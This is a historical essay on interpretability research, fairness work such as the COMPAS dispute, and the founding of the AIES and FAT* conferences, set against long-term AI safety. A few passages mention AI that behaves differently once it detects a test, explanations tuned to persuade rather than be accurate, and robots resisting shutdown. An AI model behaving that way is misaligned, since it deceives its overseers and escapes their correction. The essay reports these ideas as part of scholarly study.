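In Montréal, Cynthia Dwork had wanted a clearer definition of interpretability before anyone drew conclusions about it. Zachary Lipton, who also worked on intrinsic fear, took up the problem at the 2016 ICML workshop. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that researchers were using the word for several different things. Some wanted to trust a model, while others wanted to find causes, predict how a model would behave in new conditions, give decision-makers more information, or check for discrimination. He thought these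 aims all involved a mismatch between the score a model is trained to improve and the consequences of using it in the real world.

He divided the methods into two groups. The first is meant to provide transparency, which can mean that a person can work through the whole calculation, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that researchers understand how the training algorithm behaves. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are transparent in the third sense. But nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a small neural network may be easier to follow. The weights can also be misleading, since a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether it includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

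The other group consists of post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a model without showing how it works. In one example, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka altered images to stimulate chosen parts of an image-recognition network more strongly. Dog faces appeared all over the images, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals.

Lipton warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but false, especially when developers tune them to satisfy people. He compared this to university admissions, where officials have used words such as "leadership" to disguise discrimination. This warning is the part of his paper closest to long-term safety. The 2015 paper on corrigibility required a system not to deceive its programmers, but training that rewards convincing explanations may reward inaccurate ones.

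He also warned people who wanted transparency everywhere that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass human ability on complex tasks. Long-term safety is about such models, so inspection may fail where people need it most if they can trust only what they can follow step by step.

### A taxonomy of tests

At the Barcelona workshop, Finale Doshi-Velez proposed replacing the vague wish for interpretability with specific goals and tests. Two months later, she and Kim developed the proposal into a preprint, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and argued that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete.

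Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain a missile's position is, but nobody can calculate the effect of a consideration that the designers left out. For example, a medical system might recommend treatments that would control cholesterol very well, but that patients will not keep taking. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave safety as another case of incompleteness, because engineers can almost never list every situation in which a complex system might fail.

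They did not think every system needed to be interpretable. Software that sorts mail by postal code does not, and neither does aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers have studied and tested thoroughly. Mykel Kochenderfer described the validation of a collision avoidance system at the reliability workshop on the same day Doshi-Velez spoke. Thorough validation and interpretability are to some extent alternative ways to justify trust in a system.

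Their taxonomy has three kinds of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task. Researchers might test whether doctors make better diagnoses when they see a model's explanations.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simpler task that keeps the essentials. They might read an explanation and then try to predict the model's output.
- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part, and researchers measure a stand-in for understanding, such as how few inputs a model uses. This makes sense only if earlier studies with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

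Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to match their tests to their claims, so an author who says that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors. Their taxonomy gave reviewers a standard to apply but did not settle what "interpretability" meant. At the 2017 symposium, Lipton was still urging researchers to move past the word and choose between definitions. In *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch, Singh and colleagues found "considerable confusion" about the term.

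### A legal right to explanation

Both papers cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was adopted in 2016 and took effect in 2018. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that it would require algorithms to explain decisions that significantly affect people. Lipton wrote more cautiously that new regulations proposed a right to explanation, and asked how anyone could show that an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing".

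His caution was justified, because the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, which is introductory text that is not binding in itself. The binding articles entitle people to information about the logic of certain automated decisions and let them contest the outcome. Lawyers could therefore reasonably disagree about how much explanation the law required.

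Lipton thought researchers had neglected the right to contest decisions. He argued that an explanation is useful for this only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false, and if the decision changes when they do. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of three late payments. An applicant who can prove that there was only one has grounds to contest the refusal. A coloured map of the inputs that influenced the model would help the applicant much less.

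Long-term safety researchers had less at stake in this question. The law protects people affected by a decision, whereas these researchers were mainly concerned with whether operators could understand and correct a system.

### Dividing the credit

The Barcelona workshop gave one of its two best-paper talks to Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, to measure how much each input, or feature, contributes to a single prediction. Here the members are the features and the winnings are the model's output.

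Suppose a model outputs 0 when given neither of two features, 10 when given only A, 20 when given only B, and 50 when given both. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the change it makes to the output.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

A therefore gets 20 and B gets 30, which add up to 50. For any number of features n, the credit for feature i is

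φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [f(features before i, and i) − f(features before i)]

where f is the model's output and the sum runs over all n! possible orders.

The expanded version passed main-track review at NIPS the next year. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named the method SHAP and proved that its credits are the only ones with three properties. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem also applied to six existing methods that explained predictions as sums of credits, and it showed that some of them could violate one of these properties.

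Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that a program can instead try some of the combinations and fit a weighted linear model to the results. If k of M features are present, the combination gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, a combination of one or three has weight 0.25, and a combination of two has weight 0.125. An earlier method called LIME also fitted a linear model, but its designers had chosen the weights by rule of thumb. In one test the choice of weights even changed whether a feature seemed to raise or lower the prediction.

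Lundberg and Lee also compared the credits with people's intuition. In one example, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, but 2 if the patient had both. Whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each gets an average credit of 1. SHAP's credits matched people's explanations much better than those of the older methods did. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this was a human-grounded test. It showed that the credits seem fair in simple cases, but it didn't test whether they help anyone find a dangerous error in a complex model.

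The method has two limits that matter for safety. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the program fills the gaps with values from other cases, usually as if the features were independent. It may then run a medical model on an impossible patient, such as a five-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. The credits also hide interactions. In the example above, 20 of the 50 points appear only when A and B occur together, and the method gives each feature half of them. Someone who sees only the credits of 20 and 30 cannot tell that the combination matters, and some dangerous failures may come from such combinations.

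Still, the method can reveal strange patterns in a model that nobody can read directly. When Lundberg and Lee applied it to a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, marital status was the strongest predictor. They suspected this was because many people had reported a couple's joint income. A similar analysis of the pneumonia network might have exposed the asthma pattern, though a doctor would have had to recognise the danger.

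### Is interpretability necessary?

The 2017 symposium included a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability (NIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). Among the speakers, LeCun argued that it does not, and Caruana argued that it does.

According to a viewer's summary of the recording, LeCun argued mainly that testing is what ultimately matters. He compared machine learning to medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Researchers test new drugs in stages and stop a trial if too many patients die. Caruana replied with the pneumonia case and argued that people can find faults in the testing itself only when they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

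LeCun's comparison works best for trials that test the actual decision. A trial in which doctors followed the pneumonia model's advice would probably have revealed the problem, because more of the asthmatics sent home would have died. Caruana's team found the same fault without those deaths, by reading a rule. Testing is even less reassuring for the systems that worry long-term safety researchers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it. Such an agent could also pass a test and behave differently afterwards.

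Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* attributes a related view to LeCun and to David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard. Since all systems make mistakes, they suggested looking at overall patterns in a system's decisions instead of explaining each one. Weinberger wanted society to decide what a system should optimise and then hold companies to it. His proposal is attractive for self-driving cars, where people can debate how to balance speed against safety, but it assumes that people can state what they want precisely enough. Percy Liang had questioned that assumption in Montréal, and the reward-learning papers tried to do without it.

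### People who worked on both

Conference programmes and papers from these years show a small group of people with a foot in both subjects:

| Person | Interpretability | Safety and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Moderated the ICML panel in 2017 | Co-organised three reliability workshops |
| Zachary Lipton | Wrote the "Mythos" paper and spoke on a panel at the 2017 symposium | Co-wrote the paper on intrinsic fear |
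| Christopher Olah | Helped to produce the images full of dog faces | Co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| Kush Varshney | Co-organised the 2016 ICML workshop | Co-wrote a paper on the safety of machine learning |

Viktoriya Krakovna, who studied interpretability and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also belongs in this group. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited "Concrete Problems" in their first paragraph. They thanked the fairness researcher Solon Barocas and Ian Goodfellow, who spoke at two of the reliability and alignment workshops. They also cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but for their discussion of discrimination rather than the risks of superintelligence.

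The main problem that safety and interpretability researchers shared was objectives that leave something out. A safety researcher could look for a goal that the designers had not intended, a fairness researcher for discrimination that an accuracy score hides, a doctor for a pattern that past treatment had created, and a lawyer for a reason that someone could challenge. They could all use some of the same tools without having to accept each other's views about the future.

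The tools were least suited to long-term safety. Most showed which inputs influenced a prediction, whereas the papers on shutdown and reward learning were about agents that act over time and may influence their overseers. Lipton's critique left out reinforcement learning, the main setting for those papers. Two MIRI researchers helped organise the first reliability workshop, but no one from MIRI helped organise the 2016 interpretability workshops or the 2017 symposium.

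Interpretability researchers now state aims closer to those of safety researchers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) calls interpretability indispensable for "understanding, debugging, and controlling" complex AI models, but says the field still lacks general theories from which to design its methods. The paper proposes one. It also disputes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Caruana described in Barcelona, attributing it to how people design models. If that is right, developers of powerful systems would have less reason to accept a black box, but they would still need a way to tell from a readable model whether it would behave safely in untested situations.

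## How did research on fairness and accountability develop alongside?

Fairness researchers were also interested in interpretable models, because these make discrimination easier to find, and they held their own series of meetings in the same years. Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) began as a one-day workshop at NIPS 2014 and led to a separate conference in February 2018. Its participants studied software already used to make decisions about people, and most had little contact with researchers on long-term safety.

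### From a workshop to a conference

At the start of 2014, President Barack Obama called for a 90-day review of "big data". The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and recommended more technical expertise to prevent this. In response, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first FAT/ML workshop, in Montréal on 12 December 2014. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they wrote of growing anxieties about the use of machine learning in areas such as employment, health care and policing. In the full abstract, published by NeurIPS, they asked how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can be accurate without discriminating, and what "meaningful formal fairness properties" would be. Such questions could lead to main-track papers.

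Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician writing a book on the subject, spoke on the closing panel and described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* on her blog, mathbabe (2014). When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else working on them, but people from law, computer science and policy attended this event.

Michael Tschantz presented an experiment with Anupam Datta in which fake web users differed only in their stated gender. Users listed as men saw far more advertisements for career coaching that mentioned jobs paying over $200,000. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. O'Neil wondered what such a result proves, since the same test might come out differently an hour later.

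Sorelle Friedler discussed programs that sort job applications. Deleting race from the data does not help much if the program still has postcodes, which are correlated with race. Her group proposed ranking people within each group and using only those ranks, which O'Neil recognised as a form of affirmative action. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll described a cryptographic record that would prove an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. The record would not show whether the algorithm's rules were good, a limit it shared with the Liverpool group's proof about robot ethics in Austin six weeks later.

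The second workshop took place at ICML in Lille in July 2015. After that, the series left the large machine learning conferences. The third was scheduled for 18 November 2016 in New York, alongside a meeting of the Data Transparency Lab, according to its call for papers. The fourth was in Halifax, Nova Scotia, where a data-mining conference was meeting. SoGood 2017's *Related events* lists it for August 2017. A paper for the data-mining conference, *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), suggested involving a broader community in deciding what counts as fair.

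The organisers then founded a conference, FAT*, which met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, the same month as the first AIES. Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that the asterisk stands for any ending, since the conference also succeeded workshops on recommender systems and language processing. According to the conference, which was renamed ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting, a committee of 46 researchers chose 17 papers, and the organisers expected more than 450 people. The event had a waiting list. Barocas was the general chair, and Been Kim, who had organised interpretability workshops, was one of the track chairs. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a specialist in data privacy, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor.

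One of the two best papers measured how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be fairer. The other was a case study of software that helps screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* also include Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In October 2018, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* described the subject as having gone from a niche topic to a major subfield in two years.

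### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of that growth followed a public argument about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and compared them with arrest records over the following two years. They treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

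| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, which made COMPAS and later became equivant, "unequivocally" rejected this in *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, so a judge who relied on it would not be treating equally risky people differently.

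Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the numbers could look so different, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend, and the program correctly labels 400 of them high-risk. Those 400 are 80 per cent of everyone with that label, so the program also wrongly labels 100 of the 500 people who will not reoffend. The false-positive rate is therefore 100/500 = 0.2.

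In the second group, only 200 people will reoffend. The program correctly labels 160 of them high-risk and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800, a false-positive rate of 40/800 = 0.05. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the program is equally precise and misses the same share of reoffenders in both. When base rates differ, precision and the two error rates cannot all be equal across groups unless every high-risk label is correct.

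The difference in base rates explains much of the disparity ProPublica found, but not all of it. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the equation implies that the false-positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

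The base rates may be inaccurate. ProPublica counted an offence only if it led to a jail booking, so if the police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, the recorded gap is larger than the real one. The equation would still hold for the recorded figures, but equal precision would be a poor defence of the program.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the difference in average sentence between non-reoffenders in the two groups is that amount times the difference in false-positive rates. With the COMPAS rates and an extra 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, more than their white counterparts. The gap in false-positive rates persisted among people charged with minor offences who had similar criminal records.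 She thought some uses called for equal error rates, even if precision then differed between groups. But she did not want courts to abandon such programs, because a large literature showed that they tend to be more accurate than professionals' judgement.

### A theorem about scores

A second result from 2016 concerned the scores themselves instead of yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out three conditions:

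- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that of the people who get a score of 0.3, for example, 30 per cent reoffend.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have the same base rate or the program predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of reoffenders, y the average score of everyone else, and p the base rate. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate:

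p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

If x is 0.7 and y is 0.3, the equation holds only when p is 0.5. A second group with a base rate of 0.2 would have an average score of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, almost double its actual rate. The equation can hold for two different base rates only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to a human judge who estimates risks.

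ProPublica covered this research under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, which slightly overstates the result. The groups will inevitably differ on some measure, but the people who design or buy a program can choose which one. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation.

### Equal opportunity as an algorithm

Hardt, a co-founder of FAT/ML, did propose a choice in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper took a phrase from a White House report that had called for "equal opportunity by design". It passed main-track review at NIPS 2016, as the CIRL paper did.

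Hardt and colleagues began by rejecting two simpler rules. The first, hiding race or gender from the program, fails for the reason Friedler had given in 2014. The second, demographic parity, requires the program to accept the same share of each group. This lets a bank choose carefully among applicants from one group and at random from another. It would also forbid a perfectly accurate program whenever the groups repay at different rates.

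Their own rule, equalised odds, requires the true-positive and false-positive rates to be the same in every group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the good outcome, so among applicants who would repay a loan, the same share of each group must get one. An organisation can comply without retraining its program by adjusting the program's decisions afterwards, setting different thresholds for different groups and sometimes changing decisions at random.

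Matching error rates can make predictions less accurate, as the example above shows. To raise the second group's false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.2 without changing its miss rate, the organisation would keep 96 per cent of the group's high-risk labels and give the label to a random 16 per cent of the people who did not have it. The error rates would then match, but the second group's precision would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and nobody in the first group would be better off. Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in this loss of accuracy because it hurts the organisation, which then has a reason to collect data that predict well for everyone. That argument is more persuasive for a bank, which loses money on bad predictions, than for a court, where much of the harm would fall on the people given random labels.

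They also acknowledged a limit of any test that uses only the predictions, the outcomes and each person's group. Two situations can have identical statistics but different causes, and such a test cannot distinguish them even if most people would consider one fair and the other unfair.

### Law and bias at NIPS

After FAT/ML left, NIPS continued to cover the subject, holding a symposium on machine learning and the law in Barcelona in December 2016. *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes* (gcr, 2017), written by an attendee, gives as a main lesson that technologists tend to "fly in and fix everything". The attendee thought they would do better to build on legal precedent, even if this slowed them down, because lawyers had studied discrimination for decades. The notes also say that machine learning reproduces and amplifies bias by default. These are one person's impressions, but the first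 lesson is a fair warning about the papers above, which define fairness with a short formula.

The Royal Society also held a lunchtime session at that conference on its research into public attitudes. The NeurIPS abstract, *People and machines*, criticized the media for mostly covering accidents involving autonomous machines and lost jobs.

A year later Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, gave a keynote at NIPS in Long Beach called "The Trouble with Bias". She distinguished harms of allocation, in which a system denies someone a loan, a job or bail, from harms of representation, in which a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype, as when an image search for chief executives returns almost only men. Crawford argued that technical research had concentrated on allocation because it is immediate and easy to measure, while representation is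 diffuse and hard to formalise. None of the definitions in the 2016 papers would cover the image search, since nobody in it receives a wrong decision. Because keynotes are for the whole conference, the talk brought bias to a larger audience than a workshop or symposium could.

### How the two subjects differed

Fairness and long-term safety researchers both worried about objectives that leave something out, but they differed in what they thought was missing. The papers on CIRL and the off switch assumed a single person with a consistent goal that the machine had to discover. In the COMPAS dispute, everyone could state exactly what they wanted, but the demands were incompatible, so even a machine that learned human goals perfectly would still have to know whose demand to follow.

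The two groups also drew on different disciplines. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the initial focus of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, and notes that safety researchers often expressed human intentions mathematically. Fairness researchers worked with lawyers, social scientists and civil rights groups from the first workshop onward. Two of the 2014 speakers, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, had contributed to the White House report that the workshop was responding to.

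The two fields also had different funders. The MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Google, Facebook and the software company H2O.ai funded FAT*, while the Future of Life Institute paid for much of the safety work at these conferences.

The two fields probably differed most in their attitude to speculation. ProPublica could count errors in more than 7,000 real cases. Safety researchers had no such records for machines that did not exist, so they relied on theorems, simulations and hypothetical robots, such as the office-cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

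### Did long-term risk distract from present harm?

Some fairness researchers thought the attention to future machines did damage. In "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", published in *The New York Times* in June 2016, Crawford called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from the inequality that existing systems were already making worse. She suggested that the worry appealed to wealthy white men because they had less to fear from those systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the later form of this "distraction argument", which holds that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to an unlikely catastrophe is lost to people suffering harm now, many of them from marginalised groups. It also reports a complaint in the other direction, that demands for justice or inclusion are often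 too vague for an engineer to carry out.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds gaps between them. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk, and more investment does not necessarily reduce concern about harm. According to the paper, technology executives who oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves could still distract from present harms.

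*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. This is some evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of concern, though governments and funders still might.

The record of these conferences for 2014–2017 gives little support to the charge that safety work held back fairness research. Fairness research grew from one workshop to a full conference with a waiting list in just over three years, while safety was also getting more attention. The two fields relied largely on different funders. Fairness research might have grown even faster without the attention to safety, but nothing in the record suggests that safety workshops replaced fairness workshops on a conference programme.

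A common reply to the charge is that the problems are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other threats to humanity worse. A system that spreads false medical claims, for example, could make a pandemic harder to stop. This argument gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about present harms, but it is less useful to someone who thinks discrimination is urgent in its own right and does not want to justify fighting it as a way to prevent catastrophe.

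### How far apart the fields stayed

Two recent studies measured how separate safety and ethics research are. In one, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. A chain of at most five collaborations linked 16.9 per cent of pairs consisting of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

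The separation is real, but the second comparison suggests that it is moderate. The study also found that 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was 53 per cent, so most of that concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. The researchers sorted papers by keywords drawn partly from surveys based on "Concrete Problems", so their "safety" authors include many people with no interest in the long term.

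Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers engaged with the other field. The ethics papers all came from AIES and the successor of FAT*. The model placed 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category the researchers call disengagement. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Open hostility was rare, at 1.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.3 per cent of safety papers.

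Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on bias in loan decisions may have no reason to mention losing control of AI. Sorting by venue also produces some odd results. For example, Carey's paper on robots that resist shutdown would count as ethics because it was presented at AIES. Neither study covers the years before 2018, so they cannot show whether separate workshops caused the separation or reflected an existing one.

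The two fields share research problems, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks, misuse and data that change after training. They overlap most directly on value alignment. Of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, about 30 per cent dealt with moral reasoning and a quarter with learning rewards. Each topic appeared in about 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The organisers of the 2016 reliability workshops had used robustness to bring long-term safety closer to everyday engineering, but the topic seems to have done little to bring safety closer to research on fairness.

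## Why did the AAAI workshops become a conference of their own?

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans in February 2018, three weeks before the first FAT* meeting. AAAI ran it jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). AIES shared a name and several organisers with the AAAI ethics workshops, and it added full peer review by experts from several disciplines. Long-term safety has been a small part of the programme from the start.

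### Two societies and a familiar name

ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) announced the conference on 20 September 2017. Its notice, *New Conference* (2017), says only that AAAI and ACM had "joined forces", without naming any individual founder. The group's newsletter, AI Matters, later reported that the group had helped start the conference.

The notice does not mention the AAAI workshops either, but many of the same people were involved in the conference. AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists a steering committee of five, including Francesca Rossi of IBM, Vincent Conitzer and Sven Koenig. Conitzer had spoken on the value alignment panel in San Francisco, and Koenig had co-edited the Phoenix proceedings. Four of the six San Francisco organisers (Toby Walsh, Paula Boddington, Judy Goldsmith and Benjamin Kuipers) joined the programme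 committee, as did Stuart Russell and Bart Selman.

The two societies said that problems such as value alignment, biased data and job losses needed expertise from many disciplines, and they wanted to address them "in a scientific context". Rossi gave a similar reason in an interview with ACM ByteCast (2024). Her interest in the subject began during a sabbatical at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, where she was the only computer scientist among about 50 fellows. She also joined the advisory board of the Future of Life Institute.

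Working together also had practical advantages. AAAI provided logistical support and a slot just before its annual conference, and ACM published the proceedings in its digital library.

### What authors gained

AAAI's press had already archived workshop papers, so authors gained mainly from the review. Six pages plus references were due on 31 October, and the committee replied on 15 December. Reviewers had about six weeks, longer than for a typical workshop but shorter than for a main track such as ICML's.

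The programme committee included specialists in each of the conference's subjects, so a legal scholar could review a paper on liability, which at NIPS might have gone to machine learning experts.

AIES also had to accommodate the publishing habits of different disciplines. Philosophers and economists mostly build careers on journal articles, and some journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. AIES therefore let authors publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, which they could then send to a journal. Reviewers still assessed the full paper. Final versions were due a month after the meeting, so authors could revise them in light of the discussion, as they could after a workshop.

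### Three days in New Orleans

The conference ran from 1 to 3 February 2018. Those dates appear in the programme and in the full text of a retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), but the retrospective's online abstract has "February 13, 2018", probably because the dash dropped out of "1–3".

Each of the four main subjects had its own programme chair:

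- Rossi for AI
- Jason Furman of Harvard for jobs
- Gary Marchant of Arizona State University for law
- Huw Price of Cambridge for philosophy

The committee accepted 61 of 162 submissions, about 38 per cent, according to a table in a later programme (AIES, 2025), though the welcome message in the same programme lists 57 papers. Registration sold out at more than 300 people, several times the attendance of any AAAI workshop in 2016.

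The first event was a public panel at Tulane University, titled "What will Artificial Intelligence bring? Discussing the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". Boddington, Furman, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the computer scientist Peter Stone spoke to a full auditorium. The programme's description is about value alignment, data, regulation and jobs, although the title suggests a focus on long-term risk. Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei wrote in their retrospective for AI Matters that the panel touched on all the conference's main topics, including the future of AI.

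Over the next two days, authors gave 32 talks in eight sessions. Each talk lasted ten minutes, and the four speakers in each session then took questions together for twenty minutes. Kuipers compared the event to his first IJCAI, in 1973. He found both inspiring, but the papers were "all over the place" and often had little to do with one another.

Two of the invited talks dealt with moral choices by machines. Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT described an online game that had collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They meant the results to describe people's attitudes, but readers kept treating them as instructions for cars. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, argued that good values would not be enough for a machine, because many decisions are judgement calls in which one good value conflicts with another. He gave the everyday example of how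 a self-driving car should position itself in its lane. Such conflicts are a problem for value alignment too, since a car that had learned its passengers' values perfectly would still have to choose between those values.

### How much of the programme concerned long-term safety?

Only one of the 32 talks was clearly about long-term safety. In it, Ryan Carey discussed robots that resist shutdown because of an error in their reward function. His session was on value alignment, but the other speakers in it discussed subjects such as how a robot can learn social norms for moving among people.

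Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, summarised two talks on governance that came close to the subject. In one, Matthijs Maas argued that accidents are inevitable in AI systems that are complex, opaque and fast, so regulators cannot rely only on automatic fail-safes or human supervisors and should also try to reduce the features that make accidents likely.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three sources of danger in a race between countries or companies to lead in AI. Talk of a race can discourage debate and start an actual race. The race itself gives competitors a reason to neglect safety and raises the risk of conflict. If somebody wins, power may become concentrated and open to abuse. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers promote other ways of describing AI development, such as cooperation on safety. Their paper shared the best-paper award with one on explaining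 the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents.

The discussion afterwards was mostly about whether regulation was practical. An audience member asked whether regulation was needed yet, and whether it might hold back useful AI. Wallach replied that companies already needed standards for which systems they could deploy. He and Marchant favoured voluntary rules over traditional law, though Marchant admitted that such rules are hard to enforce.

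Even counted generously, only about five of the 32 talks dealt with long-term concerns. The rest covered subjects such as biased text classifiers, self-driving cars, trust in medical AI and a virtual teaching assistant. Safety had filled more than half of the day in Phoenix, mainly because one funder had chosen the afternoon's projects. In New Orleans, safety papers had to compete with all the other submissions. The programme does not show whether reviewers rejected safety papers or researchers submitted few. The second seems more likely, because researchers with technical results on safety could by then submit them to NIPS or IJCAI.

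### Growth after 2018

The number of submissions changed little between 2021 and 2023, then tripled in two years.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% |

The co-chairs of the 2025 meeting in Madrid called its selection the most competitive to date, although the acceptance rate was lower in 2023. The programme committee had grown from 44 people to 690.

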